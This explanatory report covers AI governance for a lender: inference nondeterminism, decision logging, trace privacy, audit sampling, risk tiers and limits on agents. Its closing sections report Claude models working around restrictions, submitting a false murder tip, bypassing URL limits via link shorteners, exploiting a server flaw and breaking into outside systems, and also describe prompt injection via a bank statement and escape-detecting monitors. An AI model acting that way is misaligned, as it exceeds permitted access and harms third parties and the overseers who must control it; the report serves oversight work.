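*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (pieces of text). They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

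The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It calculates 1,230 + 4 as 1,230, and adding another 4 still gives 1,230. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the varying order of additions to the server's workload. Many engineers thought the cause was a chip's parallel processors finishing at unpredictable times, but the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result on every run. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The model's answer about the bakery can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The effect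 on any one number is usually tiny, but it can reverse the choice between two almost equally probable words, which then affects everything the model writes afterwards. Borderline applications are probably affected most, because "refuse" and "approve" are nearly tied.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change slowed the software down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, or about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, an open-source program for running models, soon adopted the method and cut the slowdown to about 34%. A lender that runs an open-weight model can use this method to reproduce answers, provided it also keeps the same software versions and type of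 chip. A lender that uses a hosted model can do this only if the provider offers it.

Hosted models can also change without the lender noticing, because its software may request a model by a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI metrics*, part of a set of conventions for recording what software does, therefore has separate fields for the model requested, such as "gpt-4", and the model that answered, such as "gpt-4-0613". If the lender stores only the first, it may never learn which version assessed the bakery. The lender can't rerun that version once the provider retires it.

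Reconstructing a decision means using stored evidence to establish what happened, while reproducing it means getting the same output again. The lender needs reconstruction to answer the owner's complaint, and reproduction would add little. The model could recommend approval in September even if the January record is accurate, and another recommendation to refuse wouldn't show whether anyone had read the statements.

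Reruns can still show how consistent the model's recommendations are. If the January version is still available, the lender could run the file through it 20 times. Eleven refusals and nine approvals would mean that the original recommendation was close to a coin toss and deserved little weight. This test would have been more useful on January 20, when the officer could still have acted on the result.

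### Evidence that other companies hold

The deployer may owe the bakery's owner an explanation, but the table shows that much of the evidence comes from someone else. Piernot and Ana Jankov argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (IAPP, November 2026) that EU law has become better at assigning responsibility than at giving the responsible company access to evidence. Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or the later processing that shaped a particular result.

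The 70% confidence rule in the bakery's record is one such threshold. The model output a confidence of 74%, so the file went to an ordinary officer. If the software firm had set the threshold at 75% that week, the same output would have gone to a senior officer, who might have spotted the building work. A lender that logs only the output can't tell which threshold applied, and the provider can't help because it never knew about the rule.

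The lender can narrow the gap in its contracts. Besides notice of model changes and help with explanations, it could ask for:

- the exact model version and a request number with every answer, so that the provider can find the same request in its own logs
- the full prompt, retrieved documents and thresholds for each case, delivered with the answer
- a dated list of every change to the prompt, thresholds and processing rules
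- storage of the firm's own logs for as long as the lender has to keep its records, and longer once the lender reports a dispute
- a usable copy of the logs if the contract ends or the firm closes
- time to run final tests on a version before the provider retires it.

Delivery of the evidence with each answer is the most valuable of these terms, because a right to request it later is worth little if the firm has deleted it, been sold or gone out of business. A small lender can probably get these terms from a software firm that wants its business, but a large provider is more likely to offer its standard contract. The lender can depend less on either if the software firm sends requests through the lender's own account and logging software, so that the lender has its own record of each prompt and answer.

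None of this gives the lender the provider's full reasoning trace. Some providers return an encrypted copy, but it is worth storing as evidence only if the provider has agreed to decrypt it in a dispute and still has the key then.

### The costs of keeping everything

#### Personal data in reasoning traces

A model's reasoning trace can contain names and account numbers even if a lender removes them from the model's answers. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models fictional user profiles with 26 items each, such as age and health conditions, and had them judge whether to share an item for a task like booking a restaurant. They told the models to write placeholders instead of personal details while reasoning. Across eight reasoning models, between 19% and 78% of the traces still contained personal data, and no model used placeholders in more than about 5% of its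 traces.

Much of this seems to be simple recall. When the question is whether to share someone's age, the model tends to write the age down in its reasoning. Removing such details from the reasoning afterwards made the models less useful, so a company that cleans its traces may see the same effect.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, found a similar problem using fictional records from settings such as a hospital and a health insurer. Depending on the model, between 3% and 49% of complete replies revealed protected data only in the reasoning, where a filter that checked only final answers would have missed it. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. Most of the models also reasoned in English and sometimes translated details from German, French or Italian records. A company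 that searches its logs for a customer's diagnosis in German could therefore miss the English translation.

Both studies used open-weight models, whose traces the deployer can read and store. Customers who receive only summaries of the traces have less text to protect, but a summary can also include personal details, and some may be ones the model has inferred. For example, if the bakery owner's statements show payments to a clinic, a model might write that the owner appears to be ill. The lender would then have a guess about the owner's health that it never asked for.

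#### Deletion and zero retention

Retention rules set a minimum time for keeping records, while privacy law limits how long a company may keep personal data. The GDPR generally requires a company to delete personal data that it no longer needs, although the company may keep data that a law requires it to keep or that it needs for a legal claim. So the lender needs a reason and an end date for each kind of material it stores.

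Removing a record from a hash chain makes it impossible to recalculate the hashes that follow. VeritasChain's framework therefore handles deletion through crypto-shredding. The software encrypts each record with a separate key and calculates the hash from the encrypted version. To delete the bakery's record, the lender destroys its key. The chain still passes its check, but nobody can read the record. This works only if the lender also destroys every backup of the key, and its lawyers should confirm that the regulator accepts this as deletion.

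Some providers offer zero-retention agreements, under which they don't store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. This reduces the harm from a breach at the provider and leaves less data for a court to demand from it. But the lender then has the only copy, so if its logging failed on January 20, nobody can supply the missing prompt. A lender that signs such an agreement should have its software hold back any decision whose record didn't save properly.

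#### Disclosure in lawsuits

In news organisations' copyright case against OpenAI, the judge handling disclosure ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI objected that the order gave too little weight to users' privacy, but a district judge upheld the order on January 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards the court relied on: a reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the parties could use the material. In March the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

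The people whose conversations were in the sample had no part in the dispute. The order for 20 million logs did not affect business customers or companies that connect their software directly to OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). A lender's loan files would therefore probably not have been included. A lender is more directly exposed when someone sues it over its own decisions, as patients sued Cigna over PXDX.

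Keeping as few records as possible is risky for high-stakes decisions, because the applicant may have kept better evidence, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada. An American court may also penalise a lender that deletes material after it has reason to expect a lawsuit. A fixed deletion schedule that applies to every case is easier to defend than deciding case by case what to delete.

The lender could keep the decision record for 25 months, along with any rationale or reasoning summary the officer saw, because the officer may have relied on it. If the lender runs an open-weight model, it could also keep the full traces for about 90 days. That would give it time to search them for signs that postcodes affected recommendations, and to save the traces of disputed cases before deleting the rest. Few employees need to read these files, so the lender should restrict access and record who opens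 each one.

### Logging standards are still drafts

The main international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 24970, was not yet final in mid-2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that national standards bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026, describes three kinds of trigger for a log entry: ordinary operation, such as a user's request; automated monitoring, such as an alert that inputs have changed; and human oversight. An entry can include the time, source, type of event, content and severity. The draft requires an organisation to justify which events it logs and to specify what the system does if the log runs out of space. It also acknowledges that developers can't fully know what to log until a system is in use.

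The draft doesn't impose a fixed list of fields or a fixed format, according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association. Much of the information it calls for concerns faults, such as error codes, failed operations, repeated attempts and recovery steps. This helps an engineer find out why software crashed. But the software that handled the bakery's application didn't malfunction, and a company could probably log everything in VDE's summary without recording which tabs the officer had opened.

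In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, already uses the number "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still lists the European version as a final draft. A separate European standard for the AI Act's logging duties is at an earlier stage. The May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and it makes ISO/IEC 24970 part of its requirements. If the EU formally adopts the finished standard for this purpose, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties.

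OpenTelemetry is a more practical option for software developers. This open-source project defines common names for the data that programs record about their activity. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treats each call to a model as one "span", or unit of recorded work. With common names, a lender that uses two providers can search both sets of logs in the same way. But the names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and that they had no official release as of August 21. A lender should therefore record which version of the conventions its software used for each decision.

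Recording the text of prompts and answers is optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an earlier version, requires any tool that captures this text to let users turn capture off, partly because the text may contain personal data. With capture off, the lender would have the model's name, the time of the call and the amount of text, but not what the model received or wrote about the bakery. Even with capture on, the lender has to add records from its own loan software of what the officer saw and decided.

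## How does a company find out whether its own controls work?

A company has to test its controls on real decisions and on cases where it already knows the right answer, and the testers shouldn't be the people who run the system. Testers can work from decision records, but a lender could keep a perfect record of every refusal and still not notice that its officers never open the second model's answer. There is little public evidence on how well companies test themselves. The best comes from New York City, where employers have to publish audits of their hiring software, though many of these audits contain little information about the software.

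### Who runs, challenges and tests the system

Large companies usually divide the work of running and checking controls among three groups, which auditors call the three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, updated its description of them in July 2026. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the business unit owns the risk and runs the controls day to day. Specialist risk functions advise, monitor and challenge that unit, and internal audit gives the board an independent view of how well the controls work.

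For example, the lender's rule is that a senior officer decides whenever its two models disagree. The lending department has to follow the rule. The risk function assesses whether the rule is a good one, and might object that two models with the same blind spots will agree on many wrong refusals. Internal audit samples the disagreements, checks whether a senior officer opened each file, and finds out whether the risk function had noticed the files that nobody opened.

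Independence matters because a head of lending whose bonus depends on fast decisions has little reason to look for unopened files. The risk function is better placed to look, but it is still part of line management, as IIA-Australia's *Factsheet CAE Roadblocks 2026* (2026) points out. Internal audit is outside line management and reports to the board, so its head can raise a problem without permission from the person who caused it.

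Audit can lose this independence if, for example, its head also takes on risk duties and helps design the disagreement rule. The audit team later has to judge its own chief's work. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, companies need safeguards when this happens. In a survey cited in the IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026), 80% of audit and risk professionals saw no threat to audit's independence in the duties it shared with risk functions. This is weak reassurance, because they were judging their own arrangements.

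Even auditors who are formally independent of the lending department may let it choose the files and explain away the errors if they don't understand language models. This problem is harder to see than a lack of formal independence. A small lender may have no internal audit at all. It can hire an outside auditor or borrow someone from another department, provided that person chooses the files.

### An internal audit in five stages

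Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out the best-known scheme for an internal AI audit in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The scheme is for companies that build AI and want to find faults before launch, so a company that only deploys AI has to adapt it. The paper illustrates it with two imaginary projects, a tool that screens for child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles. The scheme is therefore a plan for an audit, with no evidence yet of how many faults it catches.

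The audit begins with scoping, in which the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and how badly, and which principles the company has promised to follow. They hardly examine the system itself at this stage. At the lender, they would note that the model recommends decisions on small-business loans, that a wrong refusal could close a sound business, and that the law forbids certain reasons for refusal.

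In the mapping stage, they work out who built each part, who uses it and how the parts fit together. They interview staff, because a problem can arise between two teams even when each has done its job properly. They also start a "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering that lists each way a part could fail and what would follow. For the lender, one entry might be a misread figure on a scanned bank statement.

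Next they collect documents and check them against a list of what should exist. Raji and colleagues recommend model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and datasheets, which describe the training data. These documents can suggest what to test. In the photo-booth example, 78% of the people in the training pictures were 45 or younger, so an auditor would want to test the booth on older faces. A deployer would collect the provider's model documentation, its contracts, its lending policy and its own decision records. Raji and colleagues let auditors request missing documents after the fact or write them themselves. This works for a description of the system but not for an officer's reasons for refusing a loan.

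During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed. They choose unusual inputs, then rank the risks by how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. For the child-abuse prediction tool, they would run varied family profiles through it to see whether race or poverty affected the predictions.

The last stage, reflection, is to compare the results with the principles from scoping and plan repairs. The photo booth might need more varied training pictures and a consent screen. The company might cancel the child-abuse tool. The auditors file all the evidence together so that someone can later reconstruct the main choices. The lender also needs to give each repair an owner, a deadline and a second test so that the report leads to changes.

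Newer guidance is closer to the situation of a company that deploys AI. Under the IIA's (2024) AI auditing framework, auditors assess the company's AI strategy and governance as well as its controls over data, algorithms and cybersecurity. The framework is meant to provide "reasonable assurance", not certainty, and includes a starter checklist for companies to adapt. In 2026 ISACA revised its own framework for IT auditors. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *ISACA Revamps IT Audit Framework*, the new edition adds AI governance and "continuous assurance", meaning checks that run throughout the year. Such checks suit a lender whose provider may change the model a week after the annual audit. COSO (2026), an American body whose internal control framework is used by companies, has also published a guide to applying it to generative AI.

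### How many decisions to check

ISACA's revision came with new guidance on sampling, and a little arithmetic shows why the sample matters so much. Suppose the auditors pick 300 of the lender's decisions at random and find no faults. If the true fault rate is p, the chance that n random decisions are all free of faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

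(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

If all 300 files are clean, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 1%. So a lender that makes 10,000 decisions a year could pass this audit with around 100 faulty ones. If the auditors find one fault in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Turned round, the same equation gives the number of cases the auditors need for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

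| True fault rate | Cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These figures hold only if the auditors draw files at random from a complete list of decisions and notice every fault in them. If they notice only half of the faults, 300 apparently clean files are compatible with a fault rate of 2%. If the lending department picks the files, the formula doesn't apply.

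#### Rare, severe errors

Random samples often miss rare faults. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 10 of the lender's 10,000 applicants a year because it treats a temporary closure as a sign of a failing business. A random sample of 300 applicants has a 26% chance of including any of those 10, so auditors would probably miss the fault, even though each refusal could ruin a company.

The auditors are much more likely to find a fault if they suspect where it lies. If 100 of the year's files involve a temporary closure and the 10 wrong refusals are all among them, checking 29 of those files gives a better than 95% chance of finding at least one wrong refusal. The list of possible failures from the mapping stage can help the auditors decide where to look, as can complaints and the files on which the two models disagreed. To test for failures that have never happened, the auditors have to invent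 files, such as one with a forged invoice or one that mixes two companies' statements.

Targeted tests don't give an overall fault rate. The lender can tell from three wrong refusals among 29 unusual files that something is broken, but not how often it affects ordinary applicants. An audit needs both targeted and random samples, and should report their results separately.

### Testing the other three controls

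To test explanations, the auditors can change the facts behind the stated reason and see whether the recommendation changes. They might take 100 refusals that cite weak cash flow, alter the accounts and bank statements so that cash flow always covers the repayments, and run both versions several times. If the model still recommends refusing 30 of the altered files, weak cash flow did not decide those cases. Either another problem would have been enough on its own, in which case the explanation should have included it, or the stated reason was false. The auditors can then change other inputs one at a time, including the postcode, to find out which. They should choose these inputs themselves and not announce them in advance.

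Testing a cross-check requires files that the first model really got wrong, not invented errors. If each model is wrong on 10% of files and their error correlation is 0.5, the second should disagree on about 45 of 100 such files. Someone still has to review those disagreements and correct the errors. If senior officers open 30 of the 45 files and correct 24, the control catches 24% of the first model's errors, not the 45% an auditor would report after testing only the models.

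Override rates are the easiest measure of expert review, since the lender only has to count how often officers reject the recommendation. They are also easy to misread. With the error rate e, catch rate c and spoiling rate f from the review formula, the override rate is

e × c + (1 − e) × f

If 10% of recommendations are wrong, and officers override half of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones, they override 5.9% of all recommendations. Officers who overrode 5.9% of recommendations at random would have the same override rate, but they would correct only 5.9% of the errors instead of half.

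A very low override rate is more informative. If officers override 0.5% of recommendations from a model that is wrong on 10% of files, they correct at most one error in twenty. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim is the same kind of warning, because the doctors couldn't have reviewed the claims in that time, whatever the right answers were. When the override rate seems reasonable, auditors have to plant errors to find out whether officers are overriding the right files.

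### A policy is not a tested control

The lender's rule about disagreements seems sound, and its software displayed the second model's answer, but nobody followed the rule for the bakery, so the lender had no working control. ISACA makes the general point that review boards and published principles show what a company intends but don't prove what happened in a given case.

New York State's AI policy now requires agencies to check how their systems perform. But Public Personnel Law's *New York state needs better oversight* (2025) reports that a state audit found agencies lacked specific procedures for testing accuracy and fairness. One agency that verified people's identities by voice had never tested the accuracy of its software.

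Surveys of companies mostly measure governance structures and confidence. BRG's *Why Audit-Ready AI Starts with Governance* cites a survey of 360 IT leaders by the research firm Gartner in the second quarter of 2025. Only 13% said they had appropriate governance structures for AI agents, and 23% were very confident that they could manage the security and governance of generative AI. The IIA's research foundation and AuditBoard, a software vendor, surveyed more than 370 senior audit leaders in North America, and four in ten thought their teams were ready to detect or respond to fraud that uses AI (IIA, 2026).

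These numbers are low, but they may still overstate how well companies govern their AI. A manager can sincerely report good governance without ever having tested a control, and neither survey verified the answers. Finding out whether the controls work requires looking at the audits themselves, which companies rarely publish.

### What New York City's hiring law revealed

New York City is an exception. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that scores or selects job applicants. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the software.

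The audit centres on the impact ratio. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

Early compliance looked poor. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore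 use the same product and have different duties, and an outsider couldn't tell which of them was complying.

The audits that did appear were often uninformative. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024. Most used data from real applicants, but the law lets auditors pool several employers' data, so an employer could publish an audit that contained little or none of its own. Some auditors used test data instead, and some of them generated the applicants' scores at random, which tends to show equal treatment however biased the software is.

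Missing data was the most common weakness. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose another 20 people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 20 were women whom the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 33%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed applicants with missing data resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

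#### The city's own checks

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement ineffective. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also phoned the city's public hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

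The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these bias audits. The department declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

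A company can copy the Comptroller's methods cheaply. Internal auditors can repeat 32 of the risk function's reviews without looking at its conclusions, then compare results. They can also submit a test complaint and see where it ends up.

Auditors first need a complete list of the company's AI systems, since they can't audit a system they don't know about. New York City's government also has trouble compiling such a list. It relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State New York (2026), although a spokesperson said the latest annual report had documented a record number.

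### Can a company be trusted to audit itself?

Critics of internal audit object that a company has a reason not to find fault with a system it profits from. Raji and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit and that an audit can turn into reputation management. The company may also prefer not to know whether its system is biased. Wright and colleagues point out that an employer could be fined at most $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day) for one continuing violation, while a published audit showing bias could help someone bring a far more expensive discrimination case. Lawyers could advise a lender against testing its refusals by postcode for the same reason.

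Defenders of internal audit argue that internal auditors can read the files, interview the officers and stop a launch, whereas outside auditors usually arrive after the system has started to affect people and may see only its outputs. Raji and colleagues add that internal audits have helped to control risk in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, though regulators in those industries also require other checks.

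The argument from access is weaker for a deployer than for the companies that Raji and colleagues had in mind. The lender's auditors can see everything that happens inside the lender, such as which tabs officers open, but they can examine the provider's model only by sending it files and reading the answers. Similarly, Wright and colleagues note that in New York neither the employer nor its hired auditor typically had direct access to the vendor's software and training data. An auditor from outside the lender would see no more of the model unless the provider granted access.

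Nor does hiring an outsider guarantee a searching audit. The city's rules left it to the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even where most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Without agreed standards, a claim that someone has audited an AI system is hard to verify, whoever did the work, as Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) argue in *Who Audits the Auditors?*

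The critics seem right that a customer or regulator has little reason to rely on a clean internal audit that nobody else has checked. But when internal auditors report a fault, the finding is more believable because it goes against their employer's interests. They are also the people most likely to discover that officers ignore the second model.

To test internal audit's favourable findings, the board could have an outside auditor choose 60 files at random from those that internal audit passed and judge them without seeing internal audit's notes. If none of the 60 has a missed fault, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the share of faulty files among those passed at about 5%. If six do, the estimated share is 10%, and the board has reason to doubt internal audit's other clean reports.

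## How should the controls change with the stakes and with the AI's freedom to act?

Controls should get stricter as the potential harm from a failure grows and as the AI can do more without human approval. Both matter much more than how advanced the model is. AI agents also need limits on what they can do, because a review afterwards may come too late. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic took more than two months to notice.

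### Sorting uses into tiers

Risk tiering means sorting a company's uses of AI by how much could go wrong, then setting controls for each group. The OCC suggests in its framework for bank examiners that the sorting may depend on the possible consequences, how much authority the bank gives the system, and how closely people oversee it. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. A misplaced decimal point in a payment rule can send $80,000 instead of $8,000 before anyone checks it, while a bad draft wastes the time of the employee who reads it.

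The OCC's framework includes four illustrative tiers. Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1 covers uses in which the AI has significant autonomy and could affect customers or money. Examiners may also consider whether the bank can reverse an action and trace an output. However, the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that the OCC sets no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier.

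A lender therefore has to assign the controls itself. With three tiers, the result might look like this:

| Control | Low: drafts and summaries for staff | Middle: recommends while a person decides, or takes small reversible actions | High: takes actions that could cause serious or irreversible harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | Links to sources | Claim, evidence, rule and uncertainty for each reason | The same at each important step, plus regular tests with altered files |
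| Expert review | The employee who uses the draft reads it | A qualified officer decides each serious case; staff sample the small actions | An expert approves each irreversible action; someone watches the rest and can stop it |
| Cross-checking | Ordinary software checks | A second model; disagreements go to a senior officer | A second model with other evidence; experts also sample the agreements |
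| Records | System log | Decision record for each case | Decision record plus every action, permission and approval |

The recommendation to refuse the bakery belongs in the middle tier if the officer really makes the decision. On paper, Cigna's doctors also decided every claim, but they spent 1.2 seconds on each, so the software was in effect refusing the claims itself and belonged in the top tier.

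A use can also move up a tier while the model stays the same. In 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, compared AI with electronic trading, which first supplied information for human decisions, then assisted the people making them, and finally traded on its own. He said weak controls become much more dangerous at each stage, so banks should have controls and clear accountability in place before moving to the next (ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024)). If the lender lets its model send refusal letters, the bakery's application moves from the middle tier to the top one.

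### Approving each action or supervising the agent

Human control of an AI system takes two main forms, defined in the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. For example, a loan officer signs each refusal. With a human on the loop, the system acts independently while a person actively monitors it and has the practical ability to intervene. For example, a fraud analyst watches an agent block suspicious card payments and can unblock a card or switch the agent off.

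Supervision suits the fraud analyst because a card payment takes seconds and can't wait for approval, and because the bank can unblock a card within minutes. A person should approve each large transfer abroad before it is sent, because under supervision alone the money would probably be gone by the time an analyst noticed a mistake.

### What changes when an agent takes hundreds of steps

Suppose the lender replaces its model with an agent that handles an application from start to finish. The agent takes 300 steps to collect the bank statements, search the public company register, email the owner, calculate cash flow and write the letter. At step 12 it opens the register entry for a different bakery with a similar name and unpaid taxes. At step 290 it recommends refusing the application because of those taxes.

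The agent could explain step 290 well and cite a genuine document, but the mistake happened at step 12, when nobody would have thought there was a decision to explain. The lender could require the agent to stop at a few fixed points and show its evidence, for instance after identifying the business and before assessing the accounts.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 300 steps is about 26% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰).

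Asking the officer to approve every step wouldn't solve this. At one minute per request, 300 requests would take five hours, and an officer who has approved 200 harmless steps has little reason to read the next one carefully. Reading the agent's record at the end of the task is far quicker, but by then the agent may have emailed the wrong person or deleted a file.

### Ordinary limits on agents

The most basic limit is narrow permissions. The lender's agent needs to read the bakery's application, but it doesn't need access to the owner's personal account or the power to release a loan. The lender's software should enforce these limits, because the model may not follow an instruction to stay within them. An applicant could also hide an instruction to approve the loan in a bank statement, an attack called prompt injection. Even if the attack works, the agent can't pay out money without access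 to the payment system.

Limits work best when someone can test them. Mayer Brown gives the example of a customer-service agent that may answer account questions and book appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability. A tester can ask the agent for a refund in 50 different ways and count how often it agrees.

Spending limits cap the damage from mistakes that nobody catches. They need to cover total spending as well as each payment, because an agent with a $500 limit per payment could pay a $2,000 invoice in four parts. With a daily limit of $5,000, the bank can lose at most that much in payments before the next morning's check.

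The lender can require human approval only for steps it can't undo, such as sending the refusal letter or releasing the money. If four of the agent's 300 steps are irreversible, the officer gets four requests and might read them all.

Someone also needs a way to stop the agent, often called a kill switch. A circuit breaker stops the agent automatically, for example when it refuses twice the usual share of applications in an hour. The lender has to plan for what happens after a stop, which may leave 40 applications half finished. Alarms that detect software crashes aren't enough, because an agent can do the wrong thing without crashing.

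Finally, a live monitor checks actions as the agent attempts them. Anthropic describes one in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When the monitor detects a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

These limits protect a company only against the losses they cover. Anthropic and the safety firm Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius run vending machines in Anthropic's offices, with people reviewing its purchase requests. It still lost money, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, partly because employees kept persuading it to accept bad deals. One employee got $200 by telling Claudius that it had already promised a discount. The reviewers were checking what Claudius bought, but much of the problem was what it charged.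 Anthropic and Andon Labs then added a second agent to negotiate prices with Claudius.

### Anthropic's models on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. It called most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026)).

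The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

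Claude had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report as saying that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions doesn't block the ones its author forgot to include. If Anthropic had instead listed what the model could do, and had its software block everything else, the model could have read the page but not sent the form.

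Instructions also failed when they covered the action. In another test, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Technical limits are stronger than instructions, but models have found ways around them too. Several models used free link-shortening services to get around a limit Anthropic had set on the length of web addresses to block attacks. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a security flaw in the server, and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation.

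Spending limits would not have helped in these cases, since none involved a payment. Human approval before each form submission would have stopped the false tip. A live monitor might have stopped it too, but only if someone had configured it to look for submitted forms. Anthropic's monitor for detecting escapes from test environments would probably not have flagged an ordinary form on a public page.

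The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, stopped the automated tests that had produced it, and told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, so the harm was small, but Anthropic's controls did not limit it.

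Another set of incidents was also discovered late. When Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests on July 23, it found that models had broken into outside organisations' systems as early as April. It stopped all such tests the same day. Complete records of the models' actions had been available for months, but they could not help prevent harm until someone read them.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring is reliable. When it tested its new safeguards on the reported cases, they blocked every one. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like and the next one may be different. Many of the incidents began with unclear or impossible tasks, which suggests that deployers could take the simple precaution of giving an agent an easy way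 to report that it can't finish. The lender should not count such reports against the agent.

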